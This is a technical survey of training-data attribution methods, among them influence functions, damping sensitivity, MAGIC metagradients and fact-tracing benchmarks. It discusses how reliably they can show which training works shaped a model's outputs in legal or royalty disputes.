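1. **Warm-start gap.** Leave-out retraining starts from new parameters, but an influence function starts from the trained model.
2. **Proximity gap.** The method adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, so the model moves less than it otherwise would.
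3. **Non-convergence gap.** Developers usually stop training early, so more training would change the model even if they removed nothing. The influence function leaves out that change.
4. **Linearisation error.** A straight-line estimate replaces the model's curved response.
5. **Solver error.** The algorithm finds only an approximate solution to the equations for that estimate.

They measured the parts by choosing 20 training examples at random and moving from full retraining to the influence estimate one change at a time. Grosse and colleagues report that the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps dominated, and trace them to networks having many equally good settings and to unfinished training. Each of these gaps is the difference between two well-defined ways of changing the model, not an arithmetic error.

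Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions approximate the penalised response of the finished model, which Grosse and colleagues later took as their target, and not leave-out retraining. They named it the proximal Bregman response function. It is the solution of

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(h_\theta(x_i),h_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

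Here θ^s denotes the trained parameters and h the model's outputs. D measures how far the outputs on the training data have moved from those of the trained model. The middle term gives example z extra weight ε, which is negative to reduce its contribution. The last term penalises movement of the parameters, with strength λ.

This defence justifies the mathematics, but it helps some users more than others. An engineer can use the response function to look for suspicious data. But an author who wants to know what the model would have been like without their book is asking about leave-out retraining, which means training the model again without it. The response function starts from the finished model, so it can miss a book that changed the course of training early on but left little trace in the final gradients.

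### Settings that reorder the results

The constant λ is known as damping. Without it, the curvature matrix of a large network usually has no inverse, so some damping is unavoidable. In the example with X and Y, adding damping to both curvatures changes the scores as follows:

| Damping | Score of X | Score of Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 20.50 | Y |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.27 | Y |
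| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | X |

As the damping term λ grows, differences in curvature matter less, and the ranking approaches the one a single training step would give. An expert who adjusts λ for numerical stability therefore also changes the specification.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, measured the effect on real data. Raising the damping of one influence-function method from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its LDS. They also found that the best settings differed between datasets and models. Results also depended on which saved version of the model was analysed. The version saved after five passes through the data gave the best results for a digit classifier but poor ones for a photograph classifier.

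More damping can make estimates worse. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) shows that the nearly flat directions, which damping suppresses most, are essential to good estimates. An expert can also suppress these directions by accident, because many methods approximate the inverse by repeating a small calculation hundreds or thousands of times, and stopping early has much the same effect as adding damping. Zhu and Cangelosi give an error formula for one such method, LiSSA. It implies that ten rounds with a step size of 1 would recover only about a tenth of the contribution from the direction with curvature 0.01, and a hundred rounds would recover 64%. An expert who reports λ but not the number of rounds has therefore disclosed only part of the damping.

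#### Curvature

Hong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate curvature matrix improves influence estimates, which was uncertain because the influence formula rests on assumptions that neural networks violate. They used networks small enough to compute the full Hessian, trained on 1,617 tiny images of digits. They simplified the Hessian step by step until they reached K-FAC, a cruder version of EK-FAC, and compared the results with about 5,000 retrained models per setting. More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total loss of LDS in an eight-layer network after different numbers of passes through the data.

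| Simplification | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the network's outputs as linear in its parameters | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignore interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Build each layer's curvature from two small matrices (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Leave out the correction of scale (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

A simplification that barely affects the estimates for a fully trained model can thus ruin them for one whose training stopped early. Hong and colleagues did not use damping or large networks, so these percentages are unlikely to hold for a commercial model. But developers of commercial models often stop training early, so the results in the first column are still a concern.

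#### Projection size and precision

Compressing gradients adds another setting, the number of projected dimensions, whose effect depends on the damping. TRAK's developers had been puzzled that its LDS sometimes fell when they kept more dimensions. Wang and colleagues traced this to too little damping. TRAK did badly with 8,192 dimensions and low damping, but once they tuned the damping, more dimensions gave better results. A party that tests one setting at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the smaller projection is more accurate.

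The way gradients are stored can also overturn a ranking. Storage is a constraint because a single uncompressed gradient for a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 62 gigabytes. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) stored each number in a compressed gradient as one bit, its sign, with a shared scale for each layer. They compared the resulting scores on GPT-2 with those from the usual 16 bits. For their own method, the correlation was between 0.89 and 0.92. For one version of LoGra, which was not designed for one-bit storage, it fell from 0.75 to −0.36 as they kept more numbers per example, which means that one-bit storage partly reversed the scores.

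Heo and colleagues' method also predicted retraining on GPT-2 better than the other compressed methods did, even when those used 16 times as much storage. On models of up to 32 billion parameters, they could check only that it agreed with EK-FAC. Closer agreement with EK-FAC was associated with a higher LDS on GPT-2, but a method that matched EK-FAC perfectly would have the same errors.

### A certificate that covered no rankings

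In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) asked whether a ranking could be guaranteed, instead of trying out different settings. For each TRAK score, they calculated an interval meant to contain every value the score could take if the training data shifted by no more than a chosen distance. They certified the order of two scores only if the intervals did not overlap. They tested this on a photograph classifier after training only its last layer, which had 5,130 parameters.

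With ordinary straight-line distance, they could certify none of the pairs, again because of division by small numbers. In the undamped example with X and Y, changing a training gradient by 0.1 in the direction with curvature 1 changes the score by 0.1, but the same change in the direction with curvature 0.01 changes it by 10. A guarantee has to allow for the worst direction, and in the real classifier this inflated the bounds by a factor of about 10,000.

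Li, Li and Chen then changed their distance measure so that a shift counts as large when it is in a direction where the training data hardly vary. This made the bound on sensitivity 76 times smaller and let them certify 68.7% of the pairs.

Both analyses used the same TRAK formula and scores but defined a small shift in the data differently. The 0% figure comes from a worst-case bound, which can be far too pessimistic, so it does not mean that every ranking would change in practice. The 68.7% figure does not measure accuracy, because a certified ranking could still differ from the results of leave-out retraining. The certificate also does not cover changes of seed. Intervals are widest for examples with high leverage, and mislabelled images had about five times the average leverage of clean ones, so incident investigators get the weakest guarantees on the scores of the examples most likely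 to be at fault.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Two experts can therefore give a court opposite rankings without either having made a mistake. One might measure the loss on a whole response while the other measures the logit of a disputed phrase, or both might use the loss but set the damping differently. Checking the arithmetic won't resolve the disagreement, and a higher LDS will do so only if the retrained models used to compute it match the question the court has to decide.

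The number of defensible choices also gives an expert room to pick a favourable result. In their language-model tests, Li and colleagues applied four gradient methods to each of four behaviours, which gave 16 rankings. If these were unrelated, a work that didn't belong near the top would still have a 56% chance of reaching the top 5% of at least one. Real rankings overlap, so the true chance is lower, but someone who sees only the chosen ranking can't tell how much lower.

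The remedy is to write down the specification before anyone computes a score for the disputed work. It has to state the behaviour as an exact formula, the change to the data, and whether the comparison model is trained from scratch or starting from the finished model. It should also list the damping, number of solver rounds, curvature method, projection size, stored precision and saved version of the model. Experts in a lawsuit can do this even though the disputed output already exists, as long as they commit to the specification before they run the calculation.

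Settings that suit one model may suit another badly, so the parties can agree in advance on a rule for choosing them instead of fixing every number. Wang and colleagues offer a rule for damping that needs no retraining. Experts would calculate an indicator between 0 and 1 from the trained model's gradients, then choose the damping that brings its average closest to 0.5. This gave an LDS close to the best available in many of their tests, and replacing 0.5 with 0.4 or 0.6 worked about as well. The rule covers only damping. To choose which behaviour to measure, the experts could plant known examples in a similar model, see which measure finds them, and commit to that measure before scoring the disputed work.

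## MAGIC: predicting how one particular model would have differed

If the specification fixes every random choice, as in single-model attribution, removing a given set of data would have changed the model in exactly one way. Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC to predict that change. Its predictions are almost perfect when a small random share of the data is removed. However, they depend on how the developer trained the model, and a claimant's catalogue is not a random share of the data.

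### One model or the average model

Let w list the weight of every training example, with 1 for an example that is present and 0 for one that is missing. Let f(w) be the output of a model trained on that data, and f̂(w) a method's prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error of the prediction splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]$$

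The first term is the reducible error, which a method can bring to zero by predicting the average output exactly. The second is the spread of outputs across seeds, which no prediction based on the data alone can reduce. Suppose half of all seeds produce models that assign probability 0.2 to a disputed line of lyrics, and the other half produce models that assign 0.6. The best possible prediction is 0.4, which is off by 0.2 for every seed.

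Fixing the seed removes the second term but makes the task harder, because the method now has to predict the quirks of one run. Running a perfect single-model method over many seeds would give the full distribution of outcomes that Mlodozeniec and colleagues want to predict, and averaging the results would give perfect average attribution. Single-model predictions can't be recovered from the average, which doesn't show which of the two lyric models a company shipped.

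### Working backwards through a training run

MAGIC computes a metagradient, which is the gradient of a model's output with respect to choices made before training. Here the choices are the data weights. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the model with all random choices fixed, saving enough intermediate states to reconstruct every step. A state holds the parameters and anything else that the optimiser, the rule for updating them, carries from step to step.
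2. At the end of the run, compute how sensitive the output is to each number in the final state.
3. Go back one update and compute how the output would have responded, through that update, to a small change in the weight of each example in the batch.
4. Convert the sensitivities into sensitivities to the state before that update, then repeat from step 3 until the start of training.
5. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps in which it appeared. This total is its influence.
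6. To predict a removal, subtract the influences of the removed examples from the original output.

A model with one parameter and two updates shows the arithmetic. The parameter starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway towards the example it sees. If it sees a 4 and then a 9, it goes from 0 to 2 and then to 5.5. The second update moved it by 3.5, so that is the influence of the 9. The first update moved it by 2, but the second halved any earlier difference, so the influence of the 4 is only 1. The order of the data changes these numbers:

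| Order | Final value | Influence of the 4 | Influence of the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 9 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 9, then 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| Average of the two | 4.875 | 0.375 | 2.875 |

The 4 raised the result in one run and lowered it in the other. Average attribution would credit the supplier of the 4 with 0.375 for both runs.

MAGIC's predictions for the single removals in the table are exactly right. If we removed both numbers from the first run, MAGIC would predict 5.5 − 4.5 = 1, but a model trained on no data stays at 0.

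Storing every state of a long run would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and reconstructs the others by rerunning parts of the training. It divides the run into k segments, then divides each segment in the same way. For T steps, it stores about k·log_k(T) states and performs the training 1 + log_k(T) times. With a million steps and k = 100, that is about 300 states and four training runs. Training must be deterministic, because a reconstructed state that differed from the original would belong to a different run.

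### Results on random removals

Ilyas and Engstrom trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on the 50,000 photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They removed a random 1% of the photographs, retrained with the same random choices, and repeated this with other random subsets. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. MAGIC's LDS on that model was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

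MAGIC's predicted changes were also about the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were off by orders of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot. A rule that depends on whether a contribution passed some threshold would need predictions of about the right size.

Other groups have reproduced the result. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library with its own implementation of MAGIC. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared the predictions with 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.98, EK-FAC scored 0.26, and SOURCE, which approximates the same backward pass from a few saved checkpoints, scored 0.39.

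Part of this gap arises because EK-FAC is meant to predict average behaviour, while these experiments test it against a single run. When Vary and colleagues compared it with outputs averaged over five seeds, also on GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, it scored 0.46. But they also averaged its scores over ten models and removed half the data, so the two figures don't show how much of the difference comes from testing against an average.

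### Smooth training and long runs

MAGIC requires training to be smooth, which means that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect on the output. Ordinary training is often not smooth. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often gave infinite or useless metagradients, so they had to redesign the routines. For language models, one change was to add a small constant inside the square root that the Adam optimiser uses to scale its updates.

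As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. The data used in those steps then gets no score. Either way, the developer has to plan for MAGIC before training, because rerunning training with a smoother setup after a lawsuit has begun would produce a different model from the one in dispute.

Both language-model results above come from fine-tuning, so they cover only the data used in that last stage. Most of the books and songs a language model trains on would be in pretraining, the much longer stage before it. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on pretraining, using small language models trained from scratch on web text and computer-generated arithmetic exercises.

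On a model with 86 million parameters and 30,518 training steps, the full backward pass failed. The sensitivities grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, doubling every 140 to 170 steps, until 45% of the scores overflowed the computer's number format. Limiting the size of the sensitivities during the backward pass made every score finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Lee and colleagues used only 12 retrained models per seed, too few for a precise estimate, but a true score near 0.96 is very unlikely. When they changed the optimiser to make training smoother, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 under the ordinary recipe.

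Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues restarted a larger model, with 152 million parameters, from saved checkpoints, trained it for 100 more steps and attributed only those steps. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. A developer could use such a window to establish how a book affected the model over the next hundred steps. This would not show whether the effect lasted until release. Speck and Shepard's passages had lost their detectable advantage by the end of training.

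Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found the same pattern in methods that need less computation and follow the training run only approximately. Errors grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and with the number of steps left in the run. For a small digit classifier, the correlation with exact retraining fell from 0.79 to 0.09 when the learning rate rose a hundredfold. The formula also has to match the optimiser. Many methods assume plain gradient descent even when the developer used AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Correcting this for GPT-2 raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried.

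In reinforcement learning, the model helps to create its own later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing an item can therefore change all the data the model trains on afterwards. Replaying the recorded data with one item missing leaves out that effect.

### Removing a whole catalogue

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes an artist whose work is in the training data of a model that later produces something similar. To find out whether the work caused the similarity, one would compare the model with a version trained without any of that work. Gunn warns that predictions that are accurate for random removals may not be accurate when many closely related examples are removed.

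If a musician has 50 songs in the data, removing a random 1% of the data takes out half a song on average, and takes out any two particular songs together only once in 10,000 draws. An LDS of 0.96 is therefore almost no evidence of how the songs affect the model together. If two of them are near-copies with almost no influence individually, MAGIC would predict almost no effect from losing both.

Lee and colleagues removed whole families of training data. Worked examples, which show each step of an arithmetic problem, made up an eighth of the data in this experiment. Without them, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when the researchers removed the same amount of data at random. Yet each family's average influence score in the short windows was small and changed sign from window to window, so someone who added up the scores of the worked examples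 could have concluded that they hardly mattered.

The comparison is imperfect because the removal experiment ran for eight passes through the data, well beyond the short windows, and the worked examples were in the same format as the test. A different use of the scores did better. Lee and colleagues counted how often each family appeared among the most helpful 5% of text blocks, relative to its share of the data. This measure put the four arithmetic families in the same order as the damage from removing them, which a random ordering would do one time in 24.

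Quirke and colleagues also tested MAGIC by removing data. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on text that included biosecurity material, then used MAGIC to score every token (a word or part of a word) by its effect on a biosecurity test. Filtering out the 10% of tokens with the most influence raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering, so MAGIC had clearly found material that affected the result. But they chose what to remove by its score, whereas a claimant's works may include helpful, harmful and irrelevant items that overlap with one another.

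Gunn proposes keeping the interactions that MAGIC discards. In the two-update example, with weights a for the 4 and b for the 9, the final value is exactly 2a + 4.5b − ab. MAGIC's straight-line prediction misses part of the −ab term, so it gets the removal of both numbers wrong. A second-order formula would get it right. Storing a term for every pair of examples is impossible with a large dataset, so Gunn stores random combinations of these terms and uses them to estimate the terms needed.

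The computation and storage grow with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so cutting the error to a tenth requires about a hundred times as much of both. Unlike MAGIC, the scheme doesn't require the disputed output in advance. Its guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, which Gunn checked only in a few experiments on microgpt, a tiny language model. Applying the scheme to a large catalogue would require a stronger version of this assumption than applying it to a handful of works.

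A developer who can reproduce the training run can test a single claimant's case more directly by retraining once without the claimant's catalogue. This gives the exact effect of the removal on every output, including interactions. The result still contains side effects of the kind that Speck and Shepard measured. One MAGIC pass takes three to five times as much compute as training and estimates the effect of every possible removal, but on only one output. MAGIC is therefore better suited to dividing responsibility for one output among many suppliers than to testing one supplier's claim.

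### Many outputs at once

A royalty scheme might need influence scores for thousands of outputs, and running one backward pass for each would take far too much computation. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of passes by mixing the outputs. Because differentiation is linear, a single backward pass on a weighted sum of outputs gives the same weighted sum of their influence scores. They do this for a limited number of mixtures, each with an additional forward pass, and estimate each output's scores from the results.

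The SPELL method chooses mixtures that give all outputs equal importance. The table gives its LDS for 500 outputs and random 1% removals, on an image classifier and on a language model fine-tuned on short children's stories.

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 photographs | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC, one per output) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the passes therefore cuts the score by about half. SPELL still beat the other low-compute methods in the comparison, but its accuracy with 100 passes is closer to EK-FAC's than to MAGIC's. If only one output is in dispute, the developer should run a full pass on it. One pass is also enough for a scheme that pays on the net influence over a fixed set of outputs, because a pass on their sum gives the exact total. This doesn't work if the scheme pays for the size of each effect regardless of sign.

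A second method, MAGE, tries to recover the influence scores as accurately as possible, so it favours outputs with large scores. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the photographs accounted for 99% of the total squared influence. With 500 passes for 1,000 photographs, MAGE matched MAGIC on that quarter, scoring 0.92, but scored 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest influences. SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59 on the same two quarters. MAGE would estimate a supplier's influence poorly if their work mattered mainly to the low-influence quarter, even if its overall error was low.

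### What it costs to check an estimator

Anyone who relies on an influence estimate has to check it against retrained models, and seed noise makes this expensive. The noise formula of Vary and colleagues shows how expensive:

$$\text{observed correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

As before, λ is the ratio of seed variation to data variation, and R is the number of retrainings averaged for each subset. The formula holds because seed noise makes the outputs more variable without changing how they vary with the predictions. A perfect estimator of average behaviour would get these scores:

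| Task | λ | One retraining | Five retrainings | Retrainings needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 32 |
| WikiText-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 4 |
| QNLI, questions and sentences | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 2 |

On CIFAR-10, for instance, one retraining gives 1/√4.43 = 0.48 and five give 1/√1.686 = 0.77. Rank correlations are slightly lower.

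Vary and colleagues measured λ with half the data removed, and the effects of smaller removals are harder to check. If the effects of examples are additive, the variance from removing a random share p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. If seed noise stayed the same, λ for CIFAR-10 would rise to about 87. A perfect estimator would then score 0.11 with one retraining per subset, and would need about 800 retrainings per subset to reach 0.95.

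MAGIC's tests avoid this problem by using the same seed throughout, which removes seed noise, so one retraining per subset is enough. But a high score then applies only to that run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of individual text blocks had correlations below 0.1 with the originals.

For average attribution, Vary and colleagues reduce the number of retrainings by estimating the seed variance and subtracting it from the total, instead of averaging over many seeds. They estimate it from the differences between at least two retrainings on each subset. This reproduced the usual five-seed score just as accurately with two to five times fewer retrainings. The advantage grows with the accuracy required. In their error bounds, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many retrainings with the correction and about a thousand times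 as many with plain averaging. In one test, a separate correction for the small number of subsets made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 without it. The experiments used 28,000 retrained models across the three tasks.

### A frontier model and the records it would need

Even with these reductions, a full check is impractical for a frontier model. A conventional test with 100 subsets and five seeds takes 500 training runs, and a fivefold reduction still leaves 100. Fixing the seed helps, but Lee and colleagues retrained 48 times to check each of their 100-step windows. A developer is unlikely to repeat a frontier pretraining run 48 times to test an expert's method.

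A developer could check the method on a fine-tuning stage, especially one that trains only a small set of added parameters. It could also check a short window of pretraining, since the compute needed for a window doesn't depend on how long the model trained before it. A smaller model trained with the same recipe could also be used, but good results there may not carry over to the full model. Lee and colleagues decline to draw conclusions across even their two model sizes. Retraining the full model once without a catalogue would be hugely expensive, but conceivable if enough money were at stake.

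All of these options except the smaller model depend on records from the original run. The developer would have to keep:

- the starting parameters, or the seed and the code that generated them;
- the exact contents and order of every batch, including any random alterations to the data;
- the learning-rate schedule and all optimiser settings;
- checkpoints that include the optimiser's internal state and the state of the random-number generator, as well as the parameters;
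- the software versions and hardware layout, because graphics processors can give slightly different results for the same calculation;
- an index showing which training examples came from which contributor.

Deng and colleagues found that hardware differences caused little of the total error in their experiments. A small difference has more time to grow in a much longer run, so a developer should test whether rerunning a saved segment reproduces the next checkpoint.

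Keeping such records is feasible at small scale. Training of Lee and colleagues' larger model hit a time limit 97% of the way through its 91,553 steps, and they resumed it from the stored parameters, optimiser state, batch position and random-number state. Rebuilding the processed dataset took 2.35 hours, longer than the 0.7 hours of training that remained.

Outsiders rarely have any of what MAGIC requires. Quirke and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final checkpoint, so other people can use MAGIC only on fine-tuning they do themselves. To apply it to pretraining, a rights holder needs the developer's cooperation or a legal order compelling it.

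## Filtered text: whether high scores point to the data that taught the model

Some researchers test influence estimates on cases where they already know the answer, instead of checking them against many retrained models. They choose an ability that a model can learn only from identifiable text, then see whether the estimates pick out that text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* with language models trained from scratch. On average the scores pointed towards the right text, but for some abilities most of the highest-scored sentences were of another kind.

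### Four grammatical patterns and several thousand facts

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without the sentences that had a given property. They treated a test question as dependent on the removed sentences only if the first model got it right and the second got it wrong. For each such question, they ranked training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

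The models were GPT-2-style and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. Each question was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model had to give the correct one a higher probability. The other properties were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and the model had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings. Few of these facts appeared often enough in Common Corpus, so the researchers also trained a model on Wikipedia. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that named both of its entities, and sentences that named only one if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

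They ranked sentences by the influence on the right answer minus the influence on the wrong one, which cancels whatever the two answers have in common. These are the results for the largest models:

| Property | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, filtered text | Right only with all text | Right only with filtered text | Targets in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 1 | 86% |
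| Negative polarity ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 1 | 51% |
| Question order ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 49 | 50% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 | 158 | 26% |

The last column shows the result of the best of three methods. K-FAC did best on the patterns, and TrackStar, a method designed for large language models, did best on the facts. Plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, did worst.

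In most combinations of property, method and model size, the target sentences scored higher on average than the others. The top ten could still be mostly other sentences, and payment or blame would depend on the top of the list. But 26% is far above chance, because all the sentences removed for hundreds of Wikipedia facts made up only 1.2% of the text.

A search of all of Wikipedia would probably have found fewer targets. To save compute, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each fact's own sentences against a sample of 5 million others, drawn from about 196 million. In a full search, nearly 40 times as many other sentences could have taken the ten places.

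The "right only with filtered text" column suggests that some test questions were unsuitable. The two models started from the same parameters but saw the data in different orders, so some answers would have changed by chance. If chance changed as many answers in one direction as in the other, about 103 of the 354 reflexive pairs did not depend on the removed sentences. Even if the top tens for those pairs contained no targets, the share for the remaining pairs would be only 43%, so chance can't explain most of the misses. For Wikipedia facts, the same reasoning leaves 103 of the 261 pairs after the chance changes are set aside, and the share for those 103 could be as high as two thirds. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest another cause for some of the reversals: deleting sentences about Warsaw also removes a rival answer to questions about other capitals.

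### Keyword search as a baseline

BM25, the standard keyword search, scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It found the reflexive sentences perfectly, did as well as the best influence method on question order, and did worse on everything else.

BM25's perfect score was nearly guaranteed by how the targets were chosen. Sindlinger and colleagues had identified reflexive sentences by looking for words such as "himself", and the paired test sentences differ only in that word, so BM25 was searching for the same words that had defined the targets. On facts, the subtraction put BM25 at a disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search effectively ignored "Paris". BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the right answer alone.

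Keyword search has been hard to beat since the first tests of this kind. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi et al., 2022) fine-tuned a language model on facts it had not learned, then tried to trace each fact to the sentences that stated it. The keyword search method BM25 beat both gradient methods and activation comparisons. But real facts can make influence methods look worse than they are. If the model has already partly learned a fact, the new sentences teach it little. It can also learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. On invented facts, which rule out both problems, the influence methods were much more competitive.

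Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters. They used TrackStar and BM25 to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for ones that stated a given fact. BM25 scored 0.592 and TrackStar 0.365, on a scale where 1 means that such a sentence always came first. They then gave the finished model one extra training step on each sentence found and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The probability rose by an average of 0.90% for TrackStar's sentences, 0.41% for BM25's, and 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact.

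A sentence can therefore be relevant to an answer without being the one that changes the model most. But the result doesn't show that fact-stating sentences mattered less during training, because a model that has already learned a sentence will gain little from seeing it again. The test also favours gradient methods, which are designed to predict the effect of this kind of small training step.

BM25 can't establish a causal contribution because it doesn't use the model. It would return the same list for a model that had never trained on any of the texts. Investigators can still use it to find candidates. If an influence method is worse than BM25 at finding planted text, that shortfall needs a good explanation.

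### Two readings of the misses

For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Either K-FAC scored the wrong sentences highly, or the model learned the facts from sentences that don't state them.

Some of the misses look like errors. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence too much weight. They also found that, for reflexives and question order, K-FAC retrieved target sentences only slightly more often for pairs the model had learned from them than for pairs it had not, a smaller gap than a score that tracked learning should show.

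Other results counted as misses may have been correct. The researchers had deleted many one-name sentences along with the two-name ones, but counted only the two-name ones as hits. Retraining showed that the fact depended on the deleted text as a whole, so for rarer names the model could have learned it partly from the one-name sentences. The grammar labels were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample for question order, only 62% of the sentences the filter caught had the pattern, and it caught only 62% of the sentences that had it.

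Models can also reach the right answer by guessing from partial evidence. Chang and colleagues' model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage TrackStar ranked first was about a different man, Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California. If the model had only associated the first name with Ethiopia, that passage could have contributed more than its subject suggests. Sindlinger and colleagues saw something similar with grammar, where most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the full pattern contained part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model prefer "himself" after "the boy".

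### Removing the high-scored text

To test which reading is right, researchers can retrain the model without the high-scored sentences that lack the property, then compare the result with retraining it without an equal number of random sentences. Removing the high-scored sentences should do more damage if the model learned from indirect evidence, and similar damage if the scores were wrong.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five small models of 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that a filter recognised as containing it, then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest. For comparison, they removed random sentences with matching lengths and word frequencies. They retrained the models with the original starting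 parameters and data order.

Removing the high-scored sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every pattern in every model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. These are some of the averages over the five models:

| Pattern | All text | Random removed | BM25 matches removed | High-scored removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural agreement | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
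| Quantifiers after "there" | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Reflexives with a distant subject | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| "Only" with "ever" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Fronted reflexives ("It's herself who...") | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing a pattern's own high-scored sentences lowered performance on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the sentences belonged to another pattern. For grammar, then, many sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues would have counted as misses probably did teach the model something.

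It is less clear what the removed text had taught the models. A model that had simply lost an ability would guess and score about 50%, but accuracy on fronted reflexives fell to 6.3%, so the retrained models consistently preferred the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for patterns the models had barely learned, removing the text may only have changed which wording they preferred in the test sentences. Some of the evidence classed as "indirect" was in fact direct. For example, one filter detected agreement only with nouns on the test's word list, so it counted "those products" as indirect.

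The experiment measures the effect of removing all 60,000 sentences together, and a minority of them could account for most of that effect. For one agreement pattern, removing only the top 20,000 caused 5.4 of the 8.6 points of extra loss. The ranking therefore carries some information within the group, but hardly enough to price a single sentence.

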